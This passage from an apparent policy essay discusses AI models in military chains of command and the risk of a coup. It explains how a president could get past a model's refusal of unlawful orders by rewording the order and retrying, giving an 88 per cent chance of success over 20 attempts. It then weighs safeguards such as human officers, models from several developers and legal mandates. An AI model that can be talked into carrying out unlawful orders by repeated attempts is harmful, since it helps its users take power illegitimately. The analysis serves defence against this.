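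Another assumption of the model is that a single refusal is enough to stop a coup. In practice, a president can often replace one colonel who refuses, so a coup may fail only if many people refuse together. Correlation between officers' decisions can then help those resisting the coup, because officers who see others refusing may join them.

Copies of an AI model are an extreme case of correlation. A thousand drones running the same model have all had the same training, so they are closer to one decision-maker than to a thousand. Suppose the model refuses an unlawful order nine times in ten. The president can reword the order and try again, and if each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance, at least one of 20 will succeed with probability

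1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent.

A human officer would remember the first 19 attempts and could report them.

#### Keeping the ability to refuse

Governments could reduce the danger by keeping humans in the most important positions, such as those responsible for releasing weapons or deploying troops inside the country. They could also use models from several developers, which might not all fail in the same way, but a single project would make this much harder.

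Developers could also train military models to refuse clearly unlawful orders, whoever gives them. The wording of an "any lawful use" clause allows such training because it does not entitle a commander to unlawful help. However, a model may mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one in the middle of a battle. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Anthropic, a supplier that added this protection without the Pentagon's consent would also risk exclusion. Congress could remove that risk by requiring the protection by law, which would also prevent a defence secretary from quietly ordering a version without it.
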